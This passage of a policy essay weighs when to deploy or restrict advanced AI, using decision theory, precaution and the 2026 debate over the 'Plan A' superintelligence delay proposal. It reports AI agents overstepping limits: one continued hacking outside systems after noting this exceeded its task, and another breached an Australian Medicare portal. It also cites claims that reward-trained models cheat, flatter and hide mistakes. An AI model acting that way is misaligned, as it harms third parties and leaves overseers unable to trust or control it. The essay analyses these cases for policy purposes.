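| What reveals harm | Can society withdraw the technology? | Deploy now | Wait one period | Never deploy |
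|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | No | 30 | 40 | 0 |
| Only use | No | 30 | 20 | 0 |
| Only use | Yes, before the second period | 50 | 20 | 0 |

In the middle row, society learns nothing by waiting and gives up the early benefit of 10, so it should deploy at once, even though deployment is irreversible and society will learn of any harm too late to avoid it. In the last row, society learns of the harm in time, and avoiding a loss of 100 in one case out of five adds another 20 in expected value.

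The middle row depends on the size of the loss. If a harmful technology would cost society L instead of 100, deploying now is worth

10 + 0.8 × 50 − 0.2L = 50 − 0.2L.

This is negative when L is above 250, and waiting without learning anything is worth even less. Never deploying is then the best choice, although society gives up a benefit it would probably have enjoyed. Economic Policy's summary makes this exception when it recommends pushing forward "unless you are really worried". People who fear extinction are worried about losses far above 250, so they can accept Gans's reasoning and still reject his advice.

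Being able to withdraw the technology doesn't always remove this limit. In the example, a harmful technology does no damage until the second period, so society always has time to react. Suppose instead that it did damage of 300 in the first period, while people were still learning whether it was harmful. Deploying it would then be worth 50 − 0.2 × 300, or −10, even if the government could later withdraw every copy. For example, if an AI system had helped start an epidemic, switching off the system wouldn't stop the epidemic.

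### Letting a few people go first

A small trial looks like a natural compromise between deploying everywhere and waiting, but Gans's assumption about detection makes it unattractive. If the chance of finding harm equals the share x of the economy that uses the technology, and those users can't go back, an early deployment to that share is worth

20 + 30x − 20x².

Deploying to three-quarters of the economy would be best, but its value of 31.25 is hardly better than that of deploying everywhere. A trial covering 5% would be worth only about 21.

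Real trials often reveal much more than this for their size. Suppose an AI tutor seriously harms one student in 50. A trial with 500 students would almost certainly include several of those harmed, and comparing them all with 500 other students could help researchers recognize the harm. In a country with five million students, that trial would include only one in 10,000. If a trial covering 5% of the economy finds any harm with probability t, it is worth 20.5 + 19t. This is better than deploying everywhere if t is above one half, and a trial certain to find the harm is worth 39.5.

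Trials matter even more when the possible loss is large. With a loss of 1,000, deploying everywhere is worth −150. A 5% trial that is certain to find any harm risks only a twentieth of that loss and is worth 30.5. A government could therefore sensibly try a technology it would otherwise have to reject.

This works only if the harm stays inside the trial. If one participant can use AI to release a virus, limiting the trial to 5% of the population may make an outbreak less likely but won't make it smaller. Trials can also miss effects that depend on everyone using the technology. A school district can measure whether an AI tutor improves its students' algebra, but not what will happen to wages when every graduate in the country has used one.

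Countries also have little reason to go first, because the first to adopt bears the harm while others learn from its experience. Gans notes that this usually leads to too little learning. In *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, Myerson (2026) warns that people may discover AI's potential for harm only when it is too late to avert, and argues that the countries that adopt first will need the most caution. Both are right, which is a reason for countries to share the burden of early trials as well as the results.

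### Acemoglu's walls and Gans's objection

The disagreement between Gans and Acemoglu became a public exchange in October 2026. Acemoglu posted a series of questions about AI on Twitter, and *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans, 2026) collects seven of them with Gans's replies. Acemoglu first asked whether the problem is superintelligence or "distorted intelligence".

Acemoglu had introduced the term in a September article, published in English as *Distorted intelligence at the AI frontier* (2026), after agents developed by OpenAI and Anthropic hacked outside systems. The Norwegian version, *Vi har bygget en motor* (Agenda Magasin, 2026), gives his explanation. AI companies train their models by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for scoring well on some measure, such as user satisfaction or tasks completed. Acemoglu thinks these measures are poor substitutes for what people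 want, and that models learn to cheat, flatter and hide mistakes to score well. He also suspects that training one general model for many separate tasks distorts its behavior in unpredictable ways, although he says nobody can be sure.

Acemoglu's main example is an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Agenda Magasin, one agent acknowledged in its reasoning log that exploiting outside systems went beyond the intended task. It carried on after reasoning that the task was otherwise impossible and that others were doing the same. Acemoglu compares such an agent to a car with a powerful engine but faulty steering and brakes, whereas many people see a supercar that has developed a will of its own and wants to take the wheel. He thinks perhaps nobody should drive the faulty car until it is roadworthy.

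As Gans describes it, Acemoglu's remedy is to put "walls on use", confining AI to safe domains and treating it more like a man-made pathogen than an everyday tool. Gans replies that a system can be both superintelligent and distorted, and that people in AI safety have traditionally feared this combination. He objects most to the walls, which he calls "anti-experimentation", because they would slow discovery and leave experiments to a few people. This objection is close to Hayek's case for letting many rivals try things. Gans believes most people would never have encountered AI under such a policy, and he admits a personal interest, because his own AI teaching start-up would probably not have been allowed.

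If harms appear only in use, officials also can't know beforehand which domains are safe. Acemoglu's proposal can partly avoid this problem if it works like the regulatory sandbox in his model with Lensman, which sorts uses by how much damage they could do. A regulator can see that an agent with access to a hospital's computers could do more damage than one that edits a spreadsheet, without knowing when either will fail. Restrictions of this kind would leave considerable room for experiment, and officials could revise them as evidence came in.

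Gans would rather deal with the risks after they appear. He is optimistic that people can learn to manage AI's distortions because they have learned to manage one another's. But people manage one another partly through restrictions in advance. A pilot has to pass tests before carrying passengers, and a new bank clerk can't approve her own loan. Human flaws also vary from person to person. If one clerk in 10,000 would falsify a record to finish a task, a bank with 10,000 clerks has one such clerk, but if an AI model would do so in a particular situation, every copy may do the same. The comparison with people is a good reason to expect that AI's faults will be manageable in many jobs, but it supports supervision and limited permissions as much as experiment.

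### Who learned of the Medicare breach

Gans's model has a single regulator who sees any harm that use reveals. An incident in Australia shows how much that can leave out. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research medical spending. Early on June 19, Australian time, after failing to get non-public data from one government body, the agent hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. The government later confirmed that the agent had retrieved both public and non-public data, according to *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026).

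OpenAI had documented the breach internally by August 12, after reviewing billions of agent runs. On September 10 it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff there read the email almost 36 hours later and confirmed the flaw on September 15. The prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email arrived, about three months after the breach occurred. In *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, Kobie (2026) reports that Anthony Albanese complained about the delay.

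OpenAI told the agency that it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patients' records or personal information. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologized for both the unauthorized access and its handling of the response. The government set up a taskforce and a rapid review, and the breach strengthened its case for an AI safety law in 2027. A defender of adaptation could reasonably say that this is how the process should work, since a fairly small harm led to reform before a large one happened.

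But the government had to rely on OpenAI to tell it about the breach, and OpenAI may have taken almost eight weeks to notice. The breach also happened during internal training and evaluation, so it isn't strictly a test of what public deployment reveals. When millions of people use a product, some of them will report its failures whether or not the company wants them to. The incident counts more against the idea that laboratories provide evidence without exposing anyone to harm. Information Age notes that the agent lacked the usual safeguards of public models. A pause on releases would not have prevented the breach, because OpenAI hadn't released the agent.

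In the two-period example, suppose the government can withdraw the technology but hears about harm in time only with probability s. Deploying now is then worth 30 + 20s, which is 50 if the government always hears in time and 40 if it does so half the time. A law requiring companies to report serious incidents within days would raise s and so strengthen the case for early deployment, which gives people who share Gans's view a good reason to support the law.

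### What a government can take back

Gans's case for speed is strongest when a regulator can reverse adoption. In June 2026, the United States government showed it could at least order a company to take models down. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026), the Commerce Department used export controls on June 12 to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. They were available again on July 1. Anthropic could comply because it hosted the models.

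A 19-day interruption shows that a model can be withdrawn, but not that withdrawal would still be easy once hospitals or tax offices depended on it. Withdrawal also doesn't undo what people have already done with a model, such as copying data or finding out how to attack a network. No withdrawal order could recall a model whose weights are already public.

Reversal also depends on having an alternative. Gans warns that by the time harms emerge, developers may have invested so much in one kind of AI that changing course is difficult or impossible. He compares this with nuclear power, where military needs influenced the choice of reactor and may have led the industry away from safer and more efficient designs. He recommends public funding for several approaches to AI, even if one dominates the market. This would cost money for years with no visible return, but it would make an order to stop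 using the dominant approach more realistic.

He also recommends preparing to limit harm, for example through social insurance and better cybersecurity. If a harmful technology does less damage, trying it is safer, but discovering the harm early is also less valuable. So in his model, when adoption is reversible and regulators learn through use, a government that has made these preparations has less reason to adopt AI quickly to find out whether it is harmful.

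Deployment is a safe way of learning only if the government both hears of the harm in time and can withdraw the technology. If each has an 80% chance and they are independent, the chance of both is 64%. If c is the chance of both and q is the chance that a period of laboratory study would detect harm, then in the two-period example deploying now is worth 30 + 20c and waiting for the study is worth 20 + 20q. Waiting is better only if q exceeds c by more than 50 percentage points, so a hosted service with good incident reporting should usually go ahead.

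If the possible loss is 1,000 instead of 100, the early benefit of 10 hardly matters, and waiting is better once q exceeds c by more than five percentage points. Society should then refuse the technology altogether unless c is above 75% or q is above 80%. Releasing a model's weights makes c close to zero, so with a loss that large, the decision to publish them would have to depend almost entirely on what researchers could find out beforehand.

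## How to choose when no probabilities can be given

The thresholds for *c* and *q* help only someone who can roughly estimate how likely AI is to do harm and how likely a study is to detect it. Someone who thinks the uncertainty about advanced AI is strictly Knightian will say that nobody can make these estimates. They can still list possible outcomes and judge roughly how good or bad each would be. Since about 1950, mathematicians and economists have studied rules for choosing using only this information. *Games Against Nature* (Milnor, 1951) was among the first papers to compare the rules by the general principles each satisfies.

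### Four rules

Suppose a government can let companies proceed with advanced AI or restrict it, and lists two possible states of the world. In one, AI is benign. In the other, AI causes a catastrophe unless the government restricts it. The payoffs are illustrative.

| Choice | AI is benign | AI is catastrophic |
|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 100 | −1,000 |
| Restrict | 20 | 0 |

Write u(a, s) for the payoff of choice a in state s. Under maximin, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed, the government looks at the worst payoff of each choice and picks the choice for which it is highest:

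max over a of [min over s of u(a, s)].

The worst payoff is −1,000 for proceeding and 0 for restricting, so the government restricts.

Under minimax regret, it compares each payoff with the best one available in the same state, B(s). The shortfall is called regret, and the government picks the choice whose largest regret is smallest:

min over a of [max over s of (B(s) − u(a, s))].

If AI is benign, restricting falls 80 short of the best choice. If AI is catastrophic, proceeding falls 1,000 short. The government restricts again, but this time it has considered the gains it would give up if AI is benign. Manski (2026) notes in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* that people sometimes confuse these two rules, although they agree only in special cases. They differ most when one state is terrible whatever anyone does. Someone using maximin would then choose based only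 on tiny differences within that state, and might give up large gains in every other state.

Equal weighting treats all n states as equally likely and picks the highest average:

max over a of [(1/n) × Σ u(a, s)].

Proceeding averages −450 and restricting averages 10, so this rule also leads to restriction.

The economists Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, proposed a rule for people who have some idea of the odds but can't settle on one set of them. Such a person keeps a whole set C of probability distributions, works out the lowest expected payoff that each choice has under any of them, and picks the choice for which that figure is highest:

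max over a of [min over p in C of Σ p(s) × u(a, s)].

The rule is the same as Savage's expected utility when C contains a single distribution, and the same as maximin when the odds are completely uncertain and C contains every possible distribution. It also covers the cases in between, and it fits the choices that most people made about Ellsberg's urn. Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that anyone whose preferences meet a short list of conditions behaves as if following the rule. The most distinctive condition, a liking for hedges, is that a person who finds two uncertain prospects equally good must find a mixture of the two at least as good as either.

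In the example, the government should proceed only if the highest chance of catastrophe in C is below 80/1,080, or about 7.4%. It should proceed if it thinks the chance is between 1% and 5%, and restrict if it thinks the chance is between 1% and 10%. This rule is more flexible than maximin, but people who disagreed about the probability of catastrophe will now disagree about the top of the range.

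### A catastrophe that AI would have prevented

So far the rules agree unless the government can set a low upper bound on the probability of catastrophe. The example can also include a third state, in which a different catastrophe is coming and AI would prevent it, such as a natural pandemic that only an AI-designed vaccine could stop in time. In this state, the payoff is 60 for proceeding and −1,000 for restricting.

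| What the rule compares | Proceed, two states | Restrict, two states | Proceed, three states | Restrict, three states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst payoff (maximin) | −1,000 | 0 | −1,000 | −1,000 |
| Largest regret (minimax regret) | 1,000 | 80 | 1,000 | 1,060 |
| Average payoff (equal weighting) | −450 | 10 | −280 | −327 |

Maximin now gives a tie, and the other two rules favor proceeding. Under Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule, a government that puts the chance of an AI catastrophe as high as 10% would also switch to proceeding if the chance of the other catastrophe might be above about 3%.

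The government has only thought of one more thing that might happen, and nobody has learned anything about how dangerous AI is. Suppose it then thinks of a fourth state, in which a dictator uses AI to stay in power forever. If proceeding has a value of −2,000 in that state and restricting has a value of 0, maximin, minimax regret and equal weighting all favor restriction again.

Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, find the same weakness in energy system planning, where officials like minimax regret because it gives them a clear procedure without disputed probabilities. They conclude that planners often replace an arbitrary set of probabilities with an equally arbitrary choice of a few scenarios. They also prove that if a planner has to set n quantities, at most n + 1 scenarios determine the answer.

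A variation on the example shows how this happens. Manski points out that a planner using minimax regret will usually divide patients between two treatments when possible, to hedge against both possible mistakes. Suppose the government can let a share x of the economy proceed with AI, and that all payoffs scale with that share. The regret is 1,000x if AI is catastrophic and 1,060(1 − x) if the other catastrophe comes. These are equal when x is about 51%, so the government should let about half of the economy proceed. The benign state does not affect this answer, which would be the same if benign AI were worth 1,000 instead of 100. The hedge also depends on AI doing half as much damage when half of the economy uses it, which would not be true of an escaped virus.

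Equal weighting also has the partition problem, as *Decisions under Ignorance* (2023) shows with a similar table. In the two-state example, a government using equal weighting would proceed if it split "benign" into 13 kinds of benign AI. Maximin and minimax regret don't have this problem, because repeating a state changes neither the worst payoff nor the largest regret.

But the choice that minimax regret recommends can change when somebody adds an option that nobody will choose. Suppose an official proposes restricting AI and spending every emergency fund on defenses against it. The payoff would be 80 if AI is dangerous, −50 if it is benign, and −1,200 if the other catastrophe comes, because no money would be left. The plan has the largest maximum regret, 1,260, so the government rejects it. But it raises the best payoff in the dangerous state from 0 to 80, which raises the maximum regret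 of proceeding from 1,000 to 1,080. The maximum regret of restricting is still 1,060, so the rule now recommends restricting. Anderson and Zachary warn that companies competing for a project could exploit this, and people who want AI restricted could too. In *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019), Manski argues that consistency across menus of options is not valuable in itself, and that what matters is how well a decision works out. This is a fair defense of the rule for a planner who draws up the menu in good faith, but a weaker one for a government that gets its options from lobbyists.

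All of these rules assume that the list of states is complete. Dominitz and Manski (2026) try to relax this assumption in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*. They give each state a number between 0 and 1 for how fully it belongs on the list, which is not a probability, so the numbers don't have to add up to one. They also add a "none of the above" state. Nobody can know the payoffs in a state that nobody has thought of, so the planner only sets limits on how much better one choice could be than the other. The planner multiplies the regret in each state by that state's number, then looks for the largest result.

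In the three-state example, suppose the listed states get full weight and the unlisted one gets half. If an unforeseen event could make proceeding up to 3,000 worse than restricting, its weighted regret is 1,500. This exceeds 1,060, so the government should restrict. But if an unforeseen event could make restricting worse by just as much, both choices have a maximum regret of 1,500, so they tie under the rule. Drawing on the economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin, Dominitz and Manski explain that precaution then requires a belief that the surprises will mostly be unpleasant and mostly come from one of the options. That belief may be reasonable for a machine more capable than its makers. People who support restriction still have to argue for the belief, because ignorance alone is as compatible with pleasant surprises as with unpleasant ones.

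### When Sunstein would accept the worst-case rule

In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, Cass Sunstein, a Harvard law professor who once oversaw federal regulation at the White House, considers when officials could sensibly use maximin. He starts from the philosopher John Rawls's three conditions for the rule: the person choosing can't rely on any probabilities, cares little about gaining more than the cautious option guarantees, and would find the worst result of the other options unacceptable. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner built a precautionary principle for climate change on these conditions and added that only realistic threats should count.

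Sunstein objects that the second condition makes the rule almost trivial, since a society should obviously remove a danger of catastrophe if it gives up practically nothing by doing so. But real precautions require large sacrifices. He writes that eliminating the worst cases of AI would also mean losing "extraordinary gains" in money, health and safety. He also imagines a society facing up to a thousand hazards that could each be catastrophic, with unknown probabilities, and as many others that are merely bad, some of them 90% likely. If it followed maximin, it might spend everything on the first group and have nothing left for harms that are very likely to happen.

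Sunstein defends maximin against two other objections. Some economists argue that only an infinitely risk-averse person would use it. Sunstein answers that this assumes the odds are known, and under Knightian uncertainty they aren't. Others, like Friedman, argue that people's choices always reveal probabilities. Sunstein replies that an observer could also infer probabilities from the choices of his two Labradors, yet the dogs still face real uncertainty. He accepts that complete uncertainty is rare in regulation, since officials can often say, for example, that a risk is above 1% and below 5%. But he thinks there are exceptions and that we are living with some of them.

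Sunstein would decide whether to use maximin by considering how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and how much people lose by avoiding it. Maximin is most attractive when one option's worst case is far worse than the other's, the possible gains are similar, and caution doesn't cause very large losses. If a new technology might at best bring $2 billion a year in net benefits and at worst lose $10 million, maximin would require a ban, and he would reject maximin in that case.

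With two states, Sunstein's test is very close to minimax regret, although he doesn't present it this way. In the first table, restricting AI gives up 80 to avoid a loss of 1,000, so it passes the test. If benign AI were worth 5,000, restricting would give up 4,980, and a government using either rule would proceed.

On AI, he asks whether the chance of horrific harm within 50 years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%, and thinks nobody has a basis for answering. He concludes that strong protective measures are reasonable when the probability of a real catastrophe is unknown and waiting to learn would be imprudent, and AI is among his examples. If people end up taking too many precautions, he writes, "well, so be it." This conclusion is hard to reconcile with his warning about extraordinary gains unless the measures he has in mind sacrifice much less than a ban would. By his own test, a rule that delays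 dangerous models for safety testing is much easier to defend than one that stops AI altogether.

### Precaution and ruin

The precautionary principle comes in weak and strong forms. Governments adopted a weak form in the 1992 Rio Declaration, which says that where serious or irreversible damage threatens, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. A legislator could accept this and still vote against every restriction on AI on the grounds that none is cost-effective.

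Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) defend a strong form of the precautionary principle in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*. They argue that if people suspect an action could severely harm the public, nobody should take it without near-certainty that it is safe, and its supporters must prove that it is. They apply this rule only to harm that could spread through a whole system and end in ruin, an irrecoverable loss such as human extinction. For other risks, they recommend ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

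One of their arguments is that small risks of ruin add up. If each action has a probability p of causing ruin, the chance that at least one of n actions does so is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each action has a one in ten thousand chance of causing ruin, the chance of ruin is about 10% after a thousand actions and 63% after ten thousand. If companies released a more powerful AI model every year and each release had a 1% chance of ending civilization, the chance of disaster over 50 years would be about 40%, even though each release might look like a reasonable gamble. This is a good reason for a regulator to limit the total risk instead of judging each model separately. But the calculation assumes that the risk per release doesn't fall. If the first release had a 1% chance of causing ruin and each later one had half the chance of the one before, the total would never reach 2%. Someone who expects AI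 to become safer with experience can accept the mathematics, but has to explain why the risk would fall fast enough to keep the total low.

Taleb and colleagues also argue that ruin is infinitely bad because it lasts forever, so any nonzero probability of ruin gives an infinite expected loss, which no benefit can outweigh. But if a world without advanced AI also has some chance of ending in extinction, both choices have an infinite expected loss, and the calculation can't distinguish a 1% chance of ruin from a 90% chance. To choose between them, a government would have to compare their probabilities of ruin, which it was already unable to do.

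Their most useful suggestion is to ask how far a harm could spread, which experts can often judge without knowing what the harm will be. They would allow small amounts of nuclear power, because an accident would stay local, but severely limit genetically modified crops, because these can breed with wild plants. They don't discuss AI, but by their test one hospital's scan-reading system calls for ordinary risk management. An AI system that could copy itself across the internet, or help somebody make a contagious virus, would come under the strong principle. They also recommend barriers that keep a failure from spreading, much like the modularity that Kay praises. Building barriers is one of the few pieces of advice that still works under ignorance, because it requires knowing what is connected to what, not having a complete list of possible accidents.

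They also use scepticism as an argument for caution. Someone who distrusts climate models, they say, should worry more about the climate, because a wider range of possible results makes ruin more likely. An equally wide range of good results doesn't compensate people who didn't survive. The same reasoning counts against the argument that AI should go ahead because nobody can predict it. The reasoning is weaker if the future without AI is just as hard to predict.

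Taleb and colleagues' main example, genetically modified crops, has not aged well. Sunstein remarks that these crops and nuclear power now look "badly out of date" as cases for worst-case thinking. Taleb and colleagues had already argued that surviving a round of Russian roulette doesn't make the game safe, and that only a very long record without harm would count as evidence of safety. But the longer that record has to be, the harder it is to meet the burden of proof, even for a technology that is in fact safe.

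### Does strong precaution forbid everything?

Critics such as Sunstein have long objected that the strong principle forbids every option, including the precaution itself. In the three-state example, nobody can prove that either proceeding or restricting is safe, yet the government has to do one or the other. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* makes a related point by treating regulation as a kind of technology, with its own benefits and harmful side effects. On that view, a regulator who demanded proof of safety from a company would have to give the public the same proof about the rule.

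Taleb and colleagues call part of this objection the "paralysis fallacy". People take a risk whenever they cross the road, but one pedestrian's death doesn't endanger everyone else, so the principle doesn't apply. This is a good answer to the claim that the principle would ban cars or kitchen knives. By the same reasoning, the principle doesn't forbid delaying a cancer drug, because the harm from the delay is serious but limited. This reasoning doesn't help when both options could end in ruin.

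Supporters of genetically modified crops warned of famine without them, and Taleb and colleagues compare this argument to telling people to play Russian roulette to escape poverty. They argue that a society should not take on a new risk of ruin to address a danger it could reduce by simpler means, such as burning less American corn as fuel. By the same reasoning, a government should ask what better ventilation, disease monitoring and vaccine factories could do before it counts on AI to stop a pandemic. If these cheaply reduced the loss in the third state from 1,000 to 200, the maximum regret of restricting would fall from 1,060 to 260. Maximin and equal weighting would also favor restriction.

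The reply succeeds only if such means exist. It is strong for pandemics, because public health officials already know many of these means, and weak for a danger that only a much more capable AI could handle. Taleb and colleagues also prefer stopping a dangerous activity to adding a new intervention, since interventions have side effects. This preference supports pausing AI if the world is fairly safe without it, which is disputed.

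Gardiner's requirement that a threat be realistic would at least remove far-fetched catastrophes from both sides of the comparison, but somebody has to decide which threats are realistic. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) describes this difficulty in the debate over whether AI systems can suffer. Many people who work on that question want low-cost protections for any system whose probability of being sentient is above some threshold. But they can't apply this principle with confidence unless they can tell with confidence which side of the threshold a system is on. A rule that restricted AI once the probability of catastrophe passed 1% would have the same problem.

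### Policies that do tolerably well in many futures

Robert Lempert and other researchers at RAND developed robust decision-making for problems such as climate change. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, contrast it with planning for a single best-estimate future. Analysts start with some candidate policies and use computers to see how each would do in a very large number of plausible futures. They then look for the conditions under which a policy fails, revise the policy to deal with them, and test it again, instead of searching for the best choice on a fixed list. Lempert (2019), in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, calls this stress testing and says its purpose is to produce better decisions without better predictions.

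Suppose a company has built an AI agent that finds security flaws in software, and a government must decide who may use it. The government could let everyone have the agent immediately, ban its use for two years, or give it only to defenders, such as software makers, hospitals and power companies, for the first six months. Much depends on how fast defenders can fix the flaws and on whether a foreign developer will release a similar agent, free to everyone, within a month, but nobody knows either. The payoffs in this table are again illustrative.

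| Future | Everyone at once | Defenders first | Two-year ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast fixes, no foreign release | 50 | 40 | 0 |
| Slow fixes, no foreign release | −200 | −60 | 0 |
| Fast fixes, foreign release | 30 | 35 | −150 |
| Slow fixes, foreign release | −200 | −170 | −250 |

The ban does badly if a foreign agent is released, because criminals would use it while hospitals obeyed the law. Immediate access for everyone does badly if fixes are slow. The largest regret is 200 for immediate access, 185 for the ban and 60 for defenders first, so defenders first would be the choice under minimax regret.

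An analyst using robust decision-making would next look for where the winning policy fails. In the second row, a six-month head start is too short, so the government could extend it until an outside auditor finds that defenders have fixed most of the serious flaws. That might improve the result from −60 to −10. In the last row, defenders first has zero regret because it is the best of the three policies, but the result is still a disaster. A longer head start wouldn't help, because criminals would already have the foreign agent. The government needs a different kind of measure, such as requiring hospitals and power companies to keep backup systems that work without a network. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) argues for making this kind of resilience a core part of national AI strategy.

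The resulting policy is precautionary because it gives defenders a head start, and adaptive because the auditor can end that head start. It is worthwhile only if the auditor can measure progress and defenders use the time. A government that handed out the agent without checking on progress might end up with a six-month delay and the same flaws.

A real analysis would have far more than four rows. Even four unknowns, such as how many flaws the agent finds and how often a hurried repair breaks something else, produce 10,000 futures if each has ten possible values. *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI*, a proposal on the forum LessWrong, recommends this approach for AI policy, with thousands of scenarios and policies that can adapt as events unfold.

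If a policy does well in 9,000 of the 10,000 futures, that doesn't mean it has a 90% chance of success, because the other 1,000 may be the most likely. Treating the share of successful futures as a probability would weight every future equally and bring back the partition problem. It is more useful to describe what the failures have in common. If nearly all of them combine slow repairs with an early foreign release, officials know to watch for those two things and prepare for them.

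The computer can vary only what somebody put into the model. In *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, Lempert (2025) accepts that experts and officials are sure to be surprised, and relies on several competing models, public deliberation and continued learning to limit the damage. A hospital's backup system also helps here because it keeps patients alive in a network failure whether or not anybody modelled the cause.

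## The 2026 dispute over a written plan for superintelligence

Analysts can test a policy against thousands of futures only if somebody has written it down in enough detail, and hardly anyone had done that for superintelligence. On July 9, 2026, Thomas Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo and four colleagues published the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a year-by-year story in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. The team, some of whom have a good record of short-term AI forecasts, thinks superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030. The AI Futures Project calls its recommended course Plan A and presents it as the "least bad plan" it knows of. Critics soon replied that nobody should attempt such a plan.

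### What the plan fixes and what it leaves open

Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text but is not listed as a co-author, summarizes the proposal in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The story assumes that the American government makes only good choices, while everyone else acts in their own interest. After a series of alarming AI models in the late 2020s, the president concludes that the race is out of control, but slowing down alone would let China take the lead. The president therefore proposes joint regulation. China accepts, partly because it is behind and would gain from an enforced tie.

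Neither government trusts the other, so the agreement has to work even if both try to cheat. Only a few companies design advanced AI chips and only a few factories make them, so the two governments can require that new chips go only to licensed customers. Inspectors trace existing chips by checking sales records and looking for data centers that use as much electricity as a city. The team estimates that inspectors would find 98.5% of these chips. The governments then move the chips to licensed data centers, where each side's auditors can monitor the other. The monitoring technology would take another year or two to develop. The team calculates that a government that hid the remaining 1.5% of chips would need more than ten years to build a decisive lead with them. The plan also deliberately leaves the great powers able to wreck one another's AI computing, which the team calls "mutually assured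 compute destruction".

Private companies keep training and selling AI, but only below a ceiling on its abilities that both governments raise together. In the mid-2030s, the governments stop raising it at about the level of the most brilliant people. Huge numbers of these AIs, locked inside guarded data centers, then work on alignment and on problems such as disease. Once experts are convinced the AIs are trustworthy, governments give the AIs the final say over decisions such as launching nuclear weapons, and superintelligence follows.

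Under what the team calls total research transparency, companies also have to publish their training methods and code. They don't publish model weights, because removing the safeguards from a finished model takes far less computing power than training a new one from published code.

| Part of the plan | Fixed in advance | Left to evidence or later choice |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Joint control, licensing and inspection | Very little |
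| Ceiling on AI's abilities | Both governments raise it together and pause near the top human level | How fast to raise it |
| Research | Regulators ban the most dangerous methods | Which methods those are |
| Transparency | Outsiders can check what companies are doing | How much companies publish |
| Alignment | No superintelligence until people have good evidence that it is safe | How to achieve it |
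| Timing | Handover of some powers first, superintelligence afterwards | The year |

The year in the title is one of the least fixed parts of the plan. Alexander says that if the AIs of 2040 want until 2100 to be sure, people should give them that time. The team asked him to stress that the pace is provisional and that they would recommend going slower or faster if their calculations changed. They don't want to wait indefinitely, because agreements break down. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in 2026. Chips also keep improving, which will eventually make secret training so easy that it can't be reliably detected.

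Plan A is comprehensive in most respects, but it makes the speed depend on results. Its largest commitments come first, when governments know least. One reader told the team that even if compulsory transparency later gives policymakers more room to adjust, it is "a very big upfront change", and that someone could reasonably think it settles too much at the start.

### Would delay buy more trials?

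*Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* quotes and answers nine objections from Krier, who works on AGI policy at Google DeepMind. He contrasts the strategies that governments usually draft, which leave options open, with a step-by-step guide worked out from first principles. He thinks such a guide might suit a narrow question, but ends up resembling the worst kinds of central planning when it covers AI and the whole economy. He doesn't object to preparing, but he wants societies to muddle through by trial and error as they always have, much as Lindblom described. He accepts precaution for a few narrow risks, such as biosecurity.

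Krier also argues that people learn about AI by building it. He thinks everyone would now be far worse off if developers had paused at GPT-2, a weak language model from 2019. The economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok made a similar point in a comment that Cowen shared and Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. Tabarrok asked what a pause in 2023 could possibly have taught anyone about making Mythos, Anthropic's 2026 model, safe. He says alignment has improved along with AI's abilities and expects this to continue, because customers want products they can control. He would not accept large sacrifices of property rights without an "extremely clear vision of the risks and solutions".

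The team replied that Plan A would allow more trial and error. In a race, they say, developers would have at most a few months to try out ways of aligning advanced AI before handing that work over to the AIs, while Plan A would give them ten more years. Larsen told Tabarrok that the plan is to scale up quickly to the level of top human experts and pause only then. This addresses the examples of GPT-2 and 2023, since the team agrees that pausing with weak systems teaches little.

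Tabarrok's question is harder to answer for the later pause. If researchers would not have learned how to make Mythos safe by studying the models of 2023, they may not learn how to make superintelligence safe by studying human-level AI in 2036. The team can answer that the 2036 pause would have far more researchers, because AIs would do most of the research. But Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who favors a complete halt, expects people and AIs working together on alignment to settle on wrong answers.

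Suppose researchers can try one approach to alignment every six months, and each has a 10% chance of being sound. If their tests never make mistakes, the chance of finding a sound approach is 10% after one try and 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%, after ten years. Now suppose the tests also pass one unsound approach in five. In each round there is a 10% chance that a sound approach passes and an 18% chance that an unsound one does. If the researchers adopt the first approach that passes, the chance that it is sound is

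0.10/(0.10 + 0.18),

or about 36%. Extra years can't raise that figure, but better tests can. If the tests passed only one unsound approach in a hundred, it would be about 92%. The team's argument for delay therefore depends on researchers using the time to improve their tests as well as to try more approaches.

The number of trials also depends on how many people are trying different things at once, which matters most to a follower of Hayek. Plan A would let dozens of companies catch up with the leaders, but a company that had to publish every new method would have less reason to invent one. Krier objects to this, while the team calls it an advantage because nobody can undo the discovery of a dangerous algorithm. Under Plan A, people would probably learn more about the kinds of AI they already have but discover new kinds more slowly. The slowdown could be a serious loss, because Alexander's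 best case requires somebody to invent a more mathematical kind of AI, whose safety researchers can prove, to replace today's systems.

### Which parts Hayek's objection reaches

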